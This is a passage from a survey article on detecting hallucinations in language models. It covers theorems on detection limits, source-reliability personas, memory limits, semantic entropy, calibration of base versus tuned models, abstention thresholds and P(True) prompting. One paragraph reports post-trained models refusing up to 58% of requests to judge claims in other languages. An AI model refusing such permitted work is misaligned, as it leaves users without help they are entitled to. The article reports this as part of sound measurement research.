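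Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm may produce only a vanishing share of the true statements, while a later one covers at least half (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*). Algorithms that omit true statements in this way need not be calibrated, so their success does not contradict the singleton bound.

### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility result concerns a detector that gives one verdict on a whole model and must answer "hallucinates" if even one of the model's infinitely many outputs is false. The theorem does not rule out a score that usually ranks true statements above false ones, which is all a person sorting statements needs. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could tell if the share of false output exceeds some threshold.

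The positive result also depends on complete labelling. In the version with labels, the adversary eventually presents every possible statement, true or false, with its correct label. The successful detector reports an error once it finds a statement labelled "false" that the model can output. It only looks statements up and does not judge unlabelled ones, so labels on a thousand false birthdays would not help it with another. Karbasi and colleagues do not establish how many labels a practical detector would need. It could work with fewer than all of them only if false statements had something in common that it could learn.

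### Cues to truth in real training text

Real training text differs from the text in the game in ways that both help and hurt a model's ability to spot false text. It contains errors, but also corrections, fact-checks and novels labeled as fiction. Its sources vary in reliability, and their style often hints at how reliable they are.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models use differences between accurate and inaccurate sources. Under their hypothesis, accurate sources share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, so a model groups them into a "truthful persona" as it learns to predict text. The model then infers from the context which persona is writing and continues accordingly.

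A simplified version of the idea treats the model's prediction as a weighted average over types of source, s:

p(answer | context) = Σ p(s | context) × p(answer | s)

Suppose careful sources wrote 30% of the documents on a topic and give the true answer 90% of the time, while careless sources wrote the other 70% and give it 20% of the time. With no hint about the source, the true answer has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. If the style of the context makes a careful source 90% likely, the probability rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. The model has learned without any labels to give the true answer when the context suggests a careful source, even though most of the documents are unreliable.

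Joshi and colleagues tested this on small models trained from scratch to predict arithmetic equations. Each equation named an invented author and used an operator with two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction. The researchers picked one meaning at random to count as true. In one version of the data, some authors used the true meanings of all the operators at least 80% of the time, and others at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each of the main authors was truthful about a different subset of operators.

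The researchers then tested the model on equations that paired an author with an operator the author had never used in training. In the first version, the model gave true answers for truthful authors and false answers for untruthful ones. In the second, it gave false answers for the most truthful of the new authors, because the most similar author in the training data had been wrong about that operator.

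The "true" meanings were chosen at random, so nothing in the equations themselves favoured them. The model learned which authors agree with each other. This helps it identify accurate text only if accurate sources agree more widely than inaccurate ones, or if other cues distinguish them. Probes could also read both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever author the equation named. A model may therefore encode the true answer but still write the false one when the context suggests an unreliable source.

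The evidence from a larger model, Alpaca, is harder to interpret, and it serves only as a comparison because Alpaca had already had post-training. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca further on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions. Human judges rated 32% of its answers to 164 other questions as truthful before this training and 58% afterwards. Training on ordinary quiz questions did not produce a similar gain, which suggests the model had learned something about truthfulness in general. But the researchers acknowledge that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, so Alpaca may partly have learned to contradict the question. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, the score rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

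The persona hypothesis covers false claims that appear in the training text, and Joshi and colleagues explicitly exclude claims that a model invents. If no source, careful or careless, gives a person's birthday, the formula averages one set of guesses with another. A prompt written like an encyclopedia entry then produces an invented date in the same style.

Fact-checks come closest to the labels in Karbasi and colleagues' second theorem. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a model could use a small number of annotated statements to sort the rest, though they did not test this. A fact-check also repeats the claim it corrects, so the pretraining loss rewards the model for predicting that claim, at least after a phrase such as "it is false that". The loss alone does not determine whether the claim also becomes more likely without that phrase.

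### Do models weigh the reliability of a source?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models learn during training to rely more on documents that look trustworthy, but Slocum, Minder and colleagues looked for this effect in *Believe It or Not* (2025) and found little sign of it.

They used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a post-trained model, so their results are again a comparison. They trained it on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting one false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, along with 40,000 ordinary web documents. The training objective resembled that of pretraining. Some versions of the synthetic documents cited well-known people and institutions, others cited believable invented ones, and others cited none. These differences did not affect how far the model's answers agreed with the false claim. Replacing technical vocabulary with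 everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

Repetition and plausibility mattered more. Models typically began to agree with the false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Training worked better when the original model already gave the claim a higher probability. Once a model had absorbed a plausible claim, warning it that it had just been trained on something false lowered its agreement only slightly. Claims that contradict basic science were less stable. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

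These results may be compatible with those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues. Every synthetic document supported the false claim, whatever source it cited, so this training gave the model no evidence that one kind of source was more accurate than another. In pretraining text, reliable and unreliable sources often contradict each other, and a model can lower its loss by learning which kind of source makes which claims.

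The same objective also teaches a model to repeat popular errors, such as the misconceptions tested by TruthfulQA. In 2021, larger models generally gave less truthful answers on that test than smaller ones. Joshi and colleagues report that a 2022 follow-up by Wei and colleagues found a U-shaped pattern, with truthfulness rising again beyond a certain size. The 2021 trend is therefore a poor basis for predicting how truthful a larger model will be.

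Misconceptions and fabrications need different remedies. A model can assign a high probability to a widespread misconception, so a filter that rejects improbable claims will miss it. But people repeat the same misconception in many places, so a label on one copy can apply to all the others. An invented birthday may appear only once, so a list of known falsehoods is unlikely to include it.

### When memory runs short

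The detectors in Karbasi and colleagues' game can store every example they see, but a language model has to fit what it learns into a fixed number of weights. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows that this limit alone can produce confident errors, even in a model trained on correctly labelled facts and non-facts.

They consider a large set of plausible claims, of which a small random subset are facts. The facts are arbitrary, like phone numbers. The model assigns each claim a probability p of being a fact, and the loss is −ln(p) for a fact and −ln(1 − p) for a non-fact. Any claim outside the set of known facts counts as a non-fact, so the model never has to guess about facts missing from its training data, unlike in the theory of Kalai and colleagues.

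With unlimited memory, the model could give every fact a score of 1 and every non-fact a score of 0. Guo and Li prove that when memory is limited and facts are rare among plausible claims, there is a single best arrangement. Every fact gets the same high score. Most non-facts get a score of 0, but a fraction q of them get exactly the same score as the facts. If the model stores b bits of information per fact, then:

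q = 2^(−b)

At 10 bits per fact, a fraction q = 1/1,024 of false claims are indistinguishable from facts. If there are a million facts among a trillion plausible claims, nearly a billion false claims get the same score as the facts. If training gives equal weight to the average loss on facts and the average loss on false claims, that score is 1/(1 + q), or 99.9%. Each extra bit per fact halves the number of these confident errors.

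A compact lookup table helps explain the result. Suppose a program assigns each claim to a slot and stores only a 10-bit code for the fact that belongs there. To check a claim, it computes the claim's code and compares it with the stored one. Every fact matches, but a false claim also matches by chance once in 1,024 times, and the program then can't distinguish it from a fact. Omitting some facts would save memory, but giving a fact a score of 0 makes the loss infinite.

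No threshold on the score can remove these errors, because any cut-off that rejects them also rejects all the facts. Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no decisions implies that a system designed to reject up to 10% of the facts can reduce the share of non-facts it accepts from one in 1,024 to about one in 3,200 with the same 10 bits. However, as the number of plausible claims grows without limit, eliminating false acceptances requires either unlimited memory or rejecting every claim.

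Guo and Li tested the prediction on small models trained from scratch to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Many non-facts scored close to 0, but some scored as high as the facts. The models used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. When the researchers increased the weight on recognising facts, the models also accepted more non-facts. A fine-tuned Qwen model, included here only for comparison, used 14–22% more than the minimum on both random 13-digit numbers and real ISBNs (book identifiers).

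The result about scores applies only indirectly to base models, because pretraining fits probabilities to text, not to true-or-false labels. The formula for yes-or-no decisions applies more broadly, to any rule that uses what a model has stored to accept or reject random facts, including a cut-off on a base model's own probabilities.

How much this matters depends on how many bits a real model uses to store such facts. Guo and Li argue that it uses far fewer than its number of weights suggests, because learning grammar and other regularities reduces the training loss more, so these take up memory first. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 synthetic personal profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million weights, answered correctly only about 40% of the time when asked about people who appeared four times in its training data. A model with 7.2 million weights wrote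 grammatical sentences about the same people but fabricated almost all of its answers.

Those people were not singletons, so limited memory can cause errors that the singleton rate does not predict. Guo and Li list bibliographic entries among the facts for which models probably have little spare memory, which may help explain why models invent references.

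## Reading confidence from probabilities and repeated answers

In a model that memorises its training data perfectly, the probabilities it assigns to its answers distinguish remembered answers from guesses. A user can look for the same difference in a real base model, without changing its weights, by checking the probabilities of a claim's tokens or by asking the same question many times and measuring how much the answers agree.

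### The probability of a claim's tokens

To score a claim this way, the software runs it through the model once and multiplies the probabilities of the claim's tokens. The product is the probability of that exact string in that context, which can differ greatly from the probability that the claim is true.

The probability of a single response can understate a model's confidence in an answer because the same answer can be worded in several ways. In an example from Nakkiran and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, the model gives Paris a total probability of 0.95, but no single wording has a probability above 0.50.

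Longer claims also score lower, because every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the usual correction, which is to take the T-th root of the product for a text of T tokens. Both texts then score 0.9. But this average can be high even when one token is very improbable. Suppose a sentence of twenty tokens contains an invented year with a probability of 0.01, while the other nineteen tokens have 0.99 each. Its corrected score is 0.79, which is higher than the 0.75 of a true sentence whose slightly unusual wording gives every token a probability of 0.75.

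Rare subjects lower the score too. The probability of a whole claim is the probability that a text raises the subject, multiplied by the probability of the statement given that subject. A true sentence about a small village can therefore score far below a false one about Paris. Putting the subject in the prompt and scoring only the answer's tokens removes most of this effect and much of the effect of length. Scoring only the answer's first token requires less computation, but that token can be ambiguous, since several American presidents are named George.

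Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems because the answer is a single letter. This makes them convenient for research, but someone checking ordinary text has no list of options to score.

### Asking the same question again

Repeated sampling replaces the probability of one wording with the frequency of one meaning:

1. Write a prompt that contains the question and a few solved examples, so that the base model continues with an answer in the same form.
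2. Sample several answers, usually at temperature 1.
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
4. Take the share of answers in the largest group, or compute the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over the groups.

If group i contains a share pᵢ of the answers, the semantic entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats here because the formula uses natural logarithms. Suppose seven of ten answers give one date, two give another and one gives a third. The largest share is 0.7, and the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. If all ten answers give different dates, the entropy is the sum of ten terms of about 0.23, or 2.30 nats.

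| How ten answers split | Largest share | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| ten different answers | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The two scores can rank questions differently. The split of 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 has a larger top share than 5, 5, but also a higher entropy. The share is easier to use when deciding whether to accept the most common answer, because it can be read directly as a probability. Entropy describes the question as a whole. With ten samples, it can't exceed 2.30 nats, whether the model is choosing among ten dates or 365.

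To group answers to non-mathematical questions, Nakkiran and colleagues reduced each answer to a short form and asked a second model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, whether pairs of answers were equivalent, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" would count as one. The confidence still comes from the base model, but the complete procedure also depends on this second model, which is post-trained. Mistakes in grouping change the score. Merging two different dates makes the base model look more confident than it is, and separating two spellings of one name makes it look less confident.

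In 2023, Manakul, Liusie and Gales proposed SelfCheckGPT, a related method for longer text. It samples more passages from the same prompt and checks whether they support each sentence of the original. Its main test used biographies written by a post-trained version of GPT-3, so the results serve only as a comparison for models without fine-tuning. Long passages are also harder to check, because the other samples may cover different parts of the person's life and so omit a true detail.

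### Calibration before and after post-training

A share can serve as a probability only if it is calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 were an early sign that base models might be calibrated, but the results covered only multiple-choice questions, and calibration was worse after reinforcement learning. Few developers have published such results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine more recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

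Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six such base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They used MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects, and read the probabilities the models gave to the letters A to D. They also tested the tuned models with and without the chat template, the markup that labels text as coming from a user or an assistant. The table gives the expected calibration error, where lower is better.

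| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The average error rises from 0.06 in the base models to 0.19 after tuning and 0.22 with the chat template, so most of the increase comes from tuning itself. Tuning makes the models' probabilities less reliable, but it also raises accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, either because the tuned models have slightly more knowledge or because they express it better.

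Multiple-choice letters are easy to score, but good calibration on them may not carry over to free answers. Nakkiran and colleagues published the largest test of whether it does in November 2025. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. The datasets included GSM8K (school math word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level math problems), TriviaQA (trivia questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o).

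Each prompt contained five solved examples, written to make the model answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after giving its reasoning. For up to 10,000 questions per dataset, the researchers sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped them. They then compared the largest group's share of the 50 answers with whether that group's answer was right.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence, even models with under a billion weights. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A small model can be wrong far more often than a large one and still be equally well calibrated, because its answers also vary more.

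Their explanation extends the argument that training reduces miscalibration at a single probability threshold. Suppose a model's most common answer is right only 60% of the time when it has a 70% share. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would then reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on the top answer's share, can lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn.

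How easy the adjustment is depends on what the network can compute before it writes anything. To make "Paris", "It's Paris" and the full sentence all slightly less likely, it has to change the probability of several different opening words. It can do this only if its internal state already predicts how its answers will be distributed. This prediction is about the network's own answers, so it does not require the correct answer.

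The researchers tested this part by training a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. They used five Qwen2.5 base models and three answer styles on GSM8K, and measured calibration on the unmodified models. Calibration was good where the add-on predicted the distribution well. Both prediction and calibration were poor when the models reasoned before answering, and when the smallest model wrote full sentences. The result supports the explanation, although the assumption about what pretraining finds remains unproved.

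Reasoning before answering breaks a base model's calibration by making it underconfident. On GSM8K, the model's most common answer is almost always correct, but the share of samples giving that answer is well below 100%. A reader who treated this share as the probability of being correct would reject many correct answers.

Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. A comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues suggests that the type of further training matters. They tested a base Mistral model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The version trained with preference optimisation was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were less so. Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, which may explain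 why those two were better calibrated.

The theory covers only a model's most common answer, so it does not imply that claims appearing in two of ten answers are true 20% of the time. The questions must also resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on a test of popular misconceptions such as TruthfulQA, though they did not run such a test.

### What it costs to remove the errors

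A calibrated model may still give little help in deciding which answers to discard. If its confidence were perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of questions, the AUROC would be only 5/6, or about 0.83, because many answers would have middling confidence.

Published results are similar. Yona and colleagues reviewed how well various confidence scores separate right from wrong answers to factual questions, and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Their examples include two post-trained models, GPT-4, which reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini, which reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. They also cite an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task, but do not name the models, so that figure is not evidence about base models in particular.

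*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. The researchers sampled twelve answers to each of 1,000 questions from two datasets, represented the answers as points, with similar answers close together, and scored each question by how scattered its points were. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat version. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, it was 0.778 for the base model and 0.681 for the chat version. The paper calls these numbers "calibration", but they measure discrimination. The results are encouraging for base models, but they come from one small model released in 2023, and each version's AUROC depends on which questions that version got wrong.

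Cox and colleagues also spread the twelve samples over six wordings of each question. This raised the chat model's AUROC to 0.836 on TriviaQA and 0.731 on Natural Questions. The base model did about as well as it had with one wording repeated, scoring 0.881 and 0.779.

Yona and colleagues used a simulation to show what an AUROC of 0.71 means in practice. Without using a language model, they generated 25,000 artificial answers, 25% of them wrong, with scores shaped to resemble a calibration plot from Nakkiran and colleagues. After making the scores almost perfectly calibrated, they raised the cut-off until errors fell from 25% to 5%, which discarded 52% of the correct answers.

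The 5% error rate is a share of all questions, including those left unanswered. Of every 100 questions, 75 originally had correct answers, and 36 of these answers remain after filtering. With the 5 remaining errors, that makes 41 answers, of which about 12% are wrong. Limiting errors to 5% of the answers shown would require a much higher cut-off, which would discard about 97% of the correct answers, according to a calculation from the score distributions in the paper's appendix. That estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions near the top of the range, but the difference is large enough that testers should state whether a filter's error rate is a share of all questions or of the answers shown.

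Fewer correct answers are lost as discrimination improves. In the simulation, reducing errors to 5% of all questions discards about 28% of the correct answers at an AUROC of 0.85, and the loss drops below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues know of no method that reaches that level on questions that demand factual knowledge. They conclude that models should express their uncertainty instead of suppressing every doubtful answer. A reader with a base model can do the equivalent by keeping doubtful claims and showing their scores. This preserves the correct claims, but someone else then has to check the doubtful ones.

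### Errors that survive repetition

Agreement between samples shows that a model gives an answer consistently, but the answer can still be false. The model can repeat a popular misconception, or a false claim that it cannot distinguish from a fact because its memory is limited.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer. It tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. A question counted as known if the model answered it correctly when always taking the most likely token and in all five samples drawn at temperature 0.5. The researchers then changed the text around the question. In one example, Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the original prompt, but named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

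Such changes led to errors on about 4% to 14% of the known questions, depending on the base model, the dataset and the type of prompt. Simhi and colleagues scored the certainty of these errors using the probability of the first answer token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each score, they chose the cut-off that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors fell on the confident side of the cut-off.

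For the base Mistral model, first-token probability missed 18% of these errors on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions. Semantic entropy missed 11% and 20%, respectively, so the extra sampling was worthwhile. For the instruction-tuned version, semantic entropy missed 23% and 31%.

Even a well-calibrated model makes some confident errors, since one in twenty answers with a score of 0.95 should be wrong. But certain questions seem especially likely to produce these errors across different prompts, which random noise alone would not explain. On Natural Questions, when semantic entropy was used to measure confidence, the base Mistral model's confident errors overlapped by 18% between prompts, compared with 6% for randomly chosen sets of its errors.

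These errors are mostly slips rather than fabrications, because the model knew the correct answer. They are also fairly rare. Realistic prompts led the base Mistral model to err on about 9% of the Natural Questions items it knew, and semantic entropy missed the errors on roughly 2% of those items. The study does not show how often a base model confidently fabricates answers about things it never learned.

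### Choosing when to answer

The right cut-off depends on how much an error costs. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error lose k points. An answer that is correct with probability c then has an expected score of:

c − k(1 − c)

The expected score from answering is above zero when the confidence c is greater than k/(1 + k), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a threshold in a test's instructions, so that everyone knows when to guess.

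| Answer only above | Penalty for an error |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 9 |

Their 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2 instead of 3, which would put the cut-off at 0.67. This matters for the answers that split 7, 2 and 1. If the top answer's share of 0.7 is calibrated, answering has an expected score of 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 with the correct penalty, so the model should abstain. With the misprinted penalty, the expected score is 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = +0.1, so the model should answer.

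Ten samples are too few when an answer's true probability is close to the 0.75 cut-off. An answer with a true probability of 0.7 will appear in at least eight of ten samples, and so pass the cut-off, about 38% of the time. With 50 samples, it will pass about 22% of the time.

The formula applies directly only to calibrated probabilities, such as a base model's top share on ordinary factual questions. Semantic entropy is not a probability, and raw scores from a post-trained model are often inflated. For these, a tester can collect labelled questions like those expected in use, try different cut-offs and choose the one that scores best on average under the actual penalty. *HACK* sets its cut-off for a different purpose, treating a rejected truth and an accepted error as equally bad and assuming equal numbers of each.

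Most tests of language models do not penalise errors in this way. They report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, so a wrong answer scores zero, the same as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue in both the preprint and the *Nature* version that this rewards guessing. Under accuracy scoring, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the expected score is −2.99. Pretraining doesn't use such test scores, so the argument mainly concerns post-training and the way people choose between models, but it also applies to comparisons of base models by accuracy alone.

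The *Nature* paper also includes a consistency test that samples two answers to each SimpleQA question, keeps the answer if they agree, and abstains if they differ. The test used post-trained models, so it is only a comparison here, but the method applies to any model that can be sampled. It can't raise accuracy over all questions, because it removes answers without adding any.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.7 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. Two samples agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on a wrong one 5% of the time. If an answer is kept only when both samples agree, 91% of the kept answers are correct, up from 70%. But the share of all attempts that yield a correct answer falls from 70% to 49%, so the filter lowers the score on a test that counts only correct answers. With a penalty of 3 for each error, the filter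 raises the expected score from −0.20 to +0.34.

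## Asking the model whether a claim is true

Repeated sampling needs a question that the model can answer many times. Someone who already has a claim, perhaps from another writer, can instead ask the model whether it is true. A base model only continues text, so the user has to write a document in which a verdict is the natural next word.

### A document that ends in a verdict

One such document lists claims with their verdicts and stops just before the last one:

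```
An editor checked each of these claims against an atlas.

Claim: The Danube flows into the Black Sea.
Verdict: True

Claim: The Rhine flows into the Baltic Sea.
Verdict: False

Claim: The Ebro flows into the Atlantic Ocean.
Verdict: False

Claim: The Loire flows into the Atlantic Ocean.
Verdict: True

Claim: The Vistula flows into the North Sea.
Verdict:
```

The examples show the format and the kind of judgement wanted. Two are true and two are false, so neither word is more common, and all four have similar wording, so style doesn't reveal the answer. The prompt ends at the colon, with no space after it, because most models treat a word and the space before it as one token.

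The software runs the prompt through the model once and reads the probabilities of the two verdicts. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.42, "False" has 0.28, and other tokens have the rest. Ignoring the other tokens gives P(True) = 0.42/(0.42 + 0.28) = 0.60. This score makes the claim seem more likely true than false, but the claim is false because the Vistula flows into the Baltic.

The model may favour "True" whatever the claim is. To estimate this bias, the user can replace the last claim with "N/A" and run the prompt again. The correction divides one ratio by the other:

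corrected odds = [p(True | claim) / p(False | claim)] ÷ [p(True | N/A) / p(False | N/A)]

If "N/A" gives 0.60 for "True" and 0.20 for "False", the bias is 3 to 1 toward "True". Dividing the original odds of 1.5 by 3 gives corrected odds of 0.5, or a probability of 0.33, so the verdict changes to false.

This correction assumes that the bias is equally strong for every claim and that "N/A" is neutral. A safer baseline is the average log odds over a few dozen labelled claims, half of them true. Either way, the correction shifts every claim's log odds by the same amount, so it changes the cut-off but not the ranking or the AUROC. The result also assumes that true and false claims are equally common. If only one claim in five is true, the odds fall by another factor of four, and the probability becomes 0.11.

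Another way to cancel a bias is to ask about both a claim and its negation, but the negation itself can affect the model's judgment. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) used GPT-4o to add "not" to true and false texts, which reversed the correct labels. It tested post-trained models, so its results serve here only as a comparison. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on HaluEval QA fell from 77% to 55%. Answer length may explain part of the drop, because reversing the labels makes that dataset's longer answers the true ones. But accuracy also fell on most of the other datasets, and the models tended to label negated text as hallucinated.

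### The origin of P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested it on four of Anthropic's base models, with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion weights. They first took existing multiple-choice questions, paired each with either its correct answer or a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked the models whether the proposed answer was true. The largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

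The models then judged their own answers, sampled at temperature 1. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school math problems, programming, and Lambada, in which the model supplies a missing word in a passage. Larger models judged their answers better in almost all cases. The 52-billion-weight model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

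Calibration depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. The researchers' "zero-shot" prompt contained the same six handwritten examples for every task, three true and three false. With this prompt, the largest model tended to give right answers noticeably higher scores than wrong ones, but the scores were inaccurate as probabilities, and nearly all its arithmetic answers scored above 0.5. Twenty labelled examples from the task improved calibration far more than they improved AUROC. A user who wants calibrated verdicts therefore needs labelled claims similar to the ones being judged.

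The model also judged its answers more accurately when it first saw five answers it had sampled for the same question. In the paper's example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The prompt lists the samples James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, then asks the model to judge "James Monroe". Showing the samples improved the verdicts on all the short-answer tasks but helped less with programs and written math solutions. It probably works partly because the model can see how often its samples agree. If so, it would not help when all five samples repeat the same falsehood.

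The models did badly when "none of the above" replaced one of the options in a multiple-choice test. Even the largest models rarely chose it when it was correct, and giving them 20 examples did not solve the problem. Asking a model to judge one claim at a time avoids this difficulty.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained their models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly, a score called P(IK), for "I know". P(IK) requires fine-tuning, so it serves only as a comparison here, but it shows that such a score can transfer poorly to new tasks. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on Lambada, where nearly all its scores were low. Training on several tasks, including Lambada, raised the Lambada AUROC to 0.85. The 20-example P(True) prompts always used examples from the task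 being tested, so their good calibration does not show that trivia examples would produce calibrated verdicts on, say, medical claims.

### Letting the model find its own labels

A user may have plenty of claims but no reliable labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that the base model finds easy to predict from one another. The score for a set of labels is:

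U = α × Σ ln p(label | its claim, all other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose that when four claims have correct labels, the model predicts each label from the other three with a probability of 0.9. The sum of the log probabilities is 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. If random labels reduce each probability to 0.5, the sum is −2.77. The labels might also be highly predictable if every claim were labelled "True", so ICM also counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question that are both labelled true.

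The search works as follows:

1. Give a few claims, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds more probable after reading the claims labelled so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

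The search can revisit claims it has already labelled and correct early mistakes. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell only moderately.

On TruthfulQA, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B judged claims correctly about 60% of the time without labelled examples. After fine-tuning on labels found by ICM, accuracy reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for correct labels and 81.9% for labels from GPT-4o. ICM finds labels without changing the model's weights, but these three figures come from fine-tuned models, so they probably overstate what a prompt alone would achieve. In a separate test that used only prompts, ICM's labels worked better than randomly corrupted labels with the same accuracy. This suggests that ICM's labels follow a pattern the base model has already learned.

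That pattern may involve more than truth. Style is unlikely to explain a score of 91%, since it gave only 69% accuracy in the two-option version of the test. But the model may have seen the test's answers in pretraining. Wen and colleagues consider this less likely because accuracy without examples was so low and because they changed the format of the questions. The first reason is weak, since a method that brings out knowledge the model doesn't show by default could also bring out memorised answers.

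ICM also works only for concepts that are "salient" to the model. In one test, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. People often write about whether common misconceptions are true, which TruthfulQA tests, so the result on that benchmark is little evidence of whether ICM can detect invented birthdays.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains ICM and related methods as ways of choosing the set of answers with the highest joint probability under the pretrained model. It argues that this model is the best available starting point because it closely approximates the source of the data. This argument supports answers that fit human writing, which could include a set of popular errors that people repeat together.

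### Checking arbitrary claims without looking anything up

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, testing 18 methods on nine sets of claims, some written by people and others generated by language models or simple templates. The three main models were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Ministral 8B Instruct and Phi-4-mini Instruct. All were post-trained, so none of the results directly shows what a base model can do.

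| Method | Training on labelled claims | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim's tokens | None | 0.688 |
| Prompted verdict | None, but ten examples in the prompt | 0.720 |
| INTRA, a classifier that reads activations | Yes | 0.733 |
| Prompted verdict with web search results | None, but ten examples in the prompt | 0.775 |

The researchers trained INTRA, their own method, and most of the other classifiers on labelled claims from one of the nine datasets. Prompting the model for a verdict came close to INTRA's average without this training, but took more computation because the model wrote out its reasoning first. Prompting was strongest on the least-known subjects, where using the probability of the claim's tokens failed. However, the model often refused to judge claims in other languages, with refusal rates of up to 58%. Refusing is more typical of post-trained models,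 so a base model might have a different problem with these claims, such as continuing with unrelated text.

Model size also matters. Prompted verdicts from GPT-4.1, a much larger post-trained model, had an average AUROC of 0.840. This is higher than the smaller models scored with search results, but well below what a reliable filter would need.

### False premises and nonsense questions

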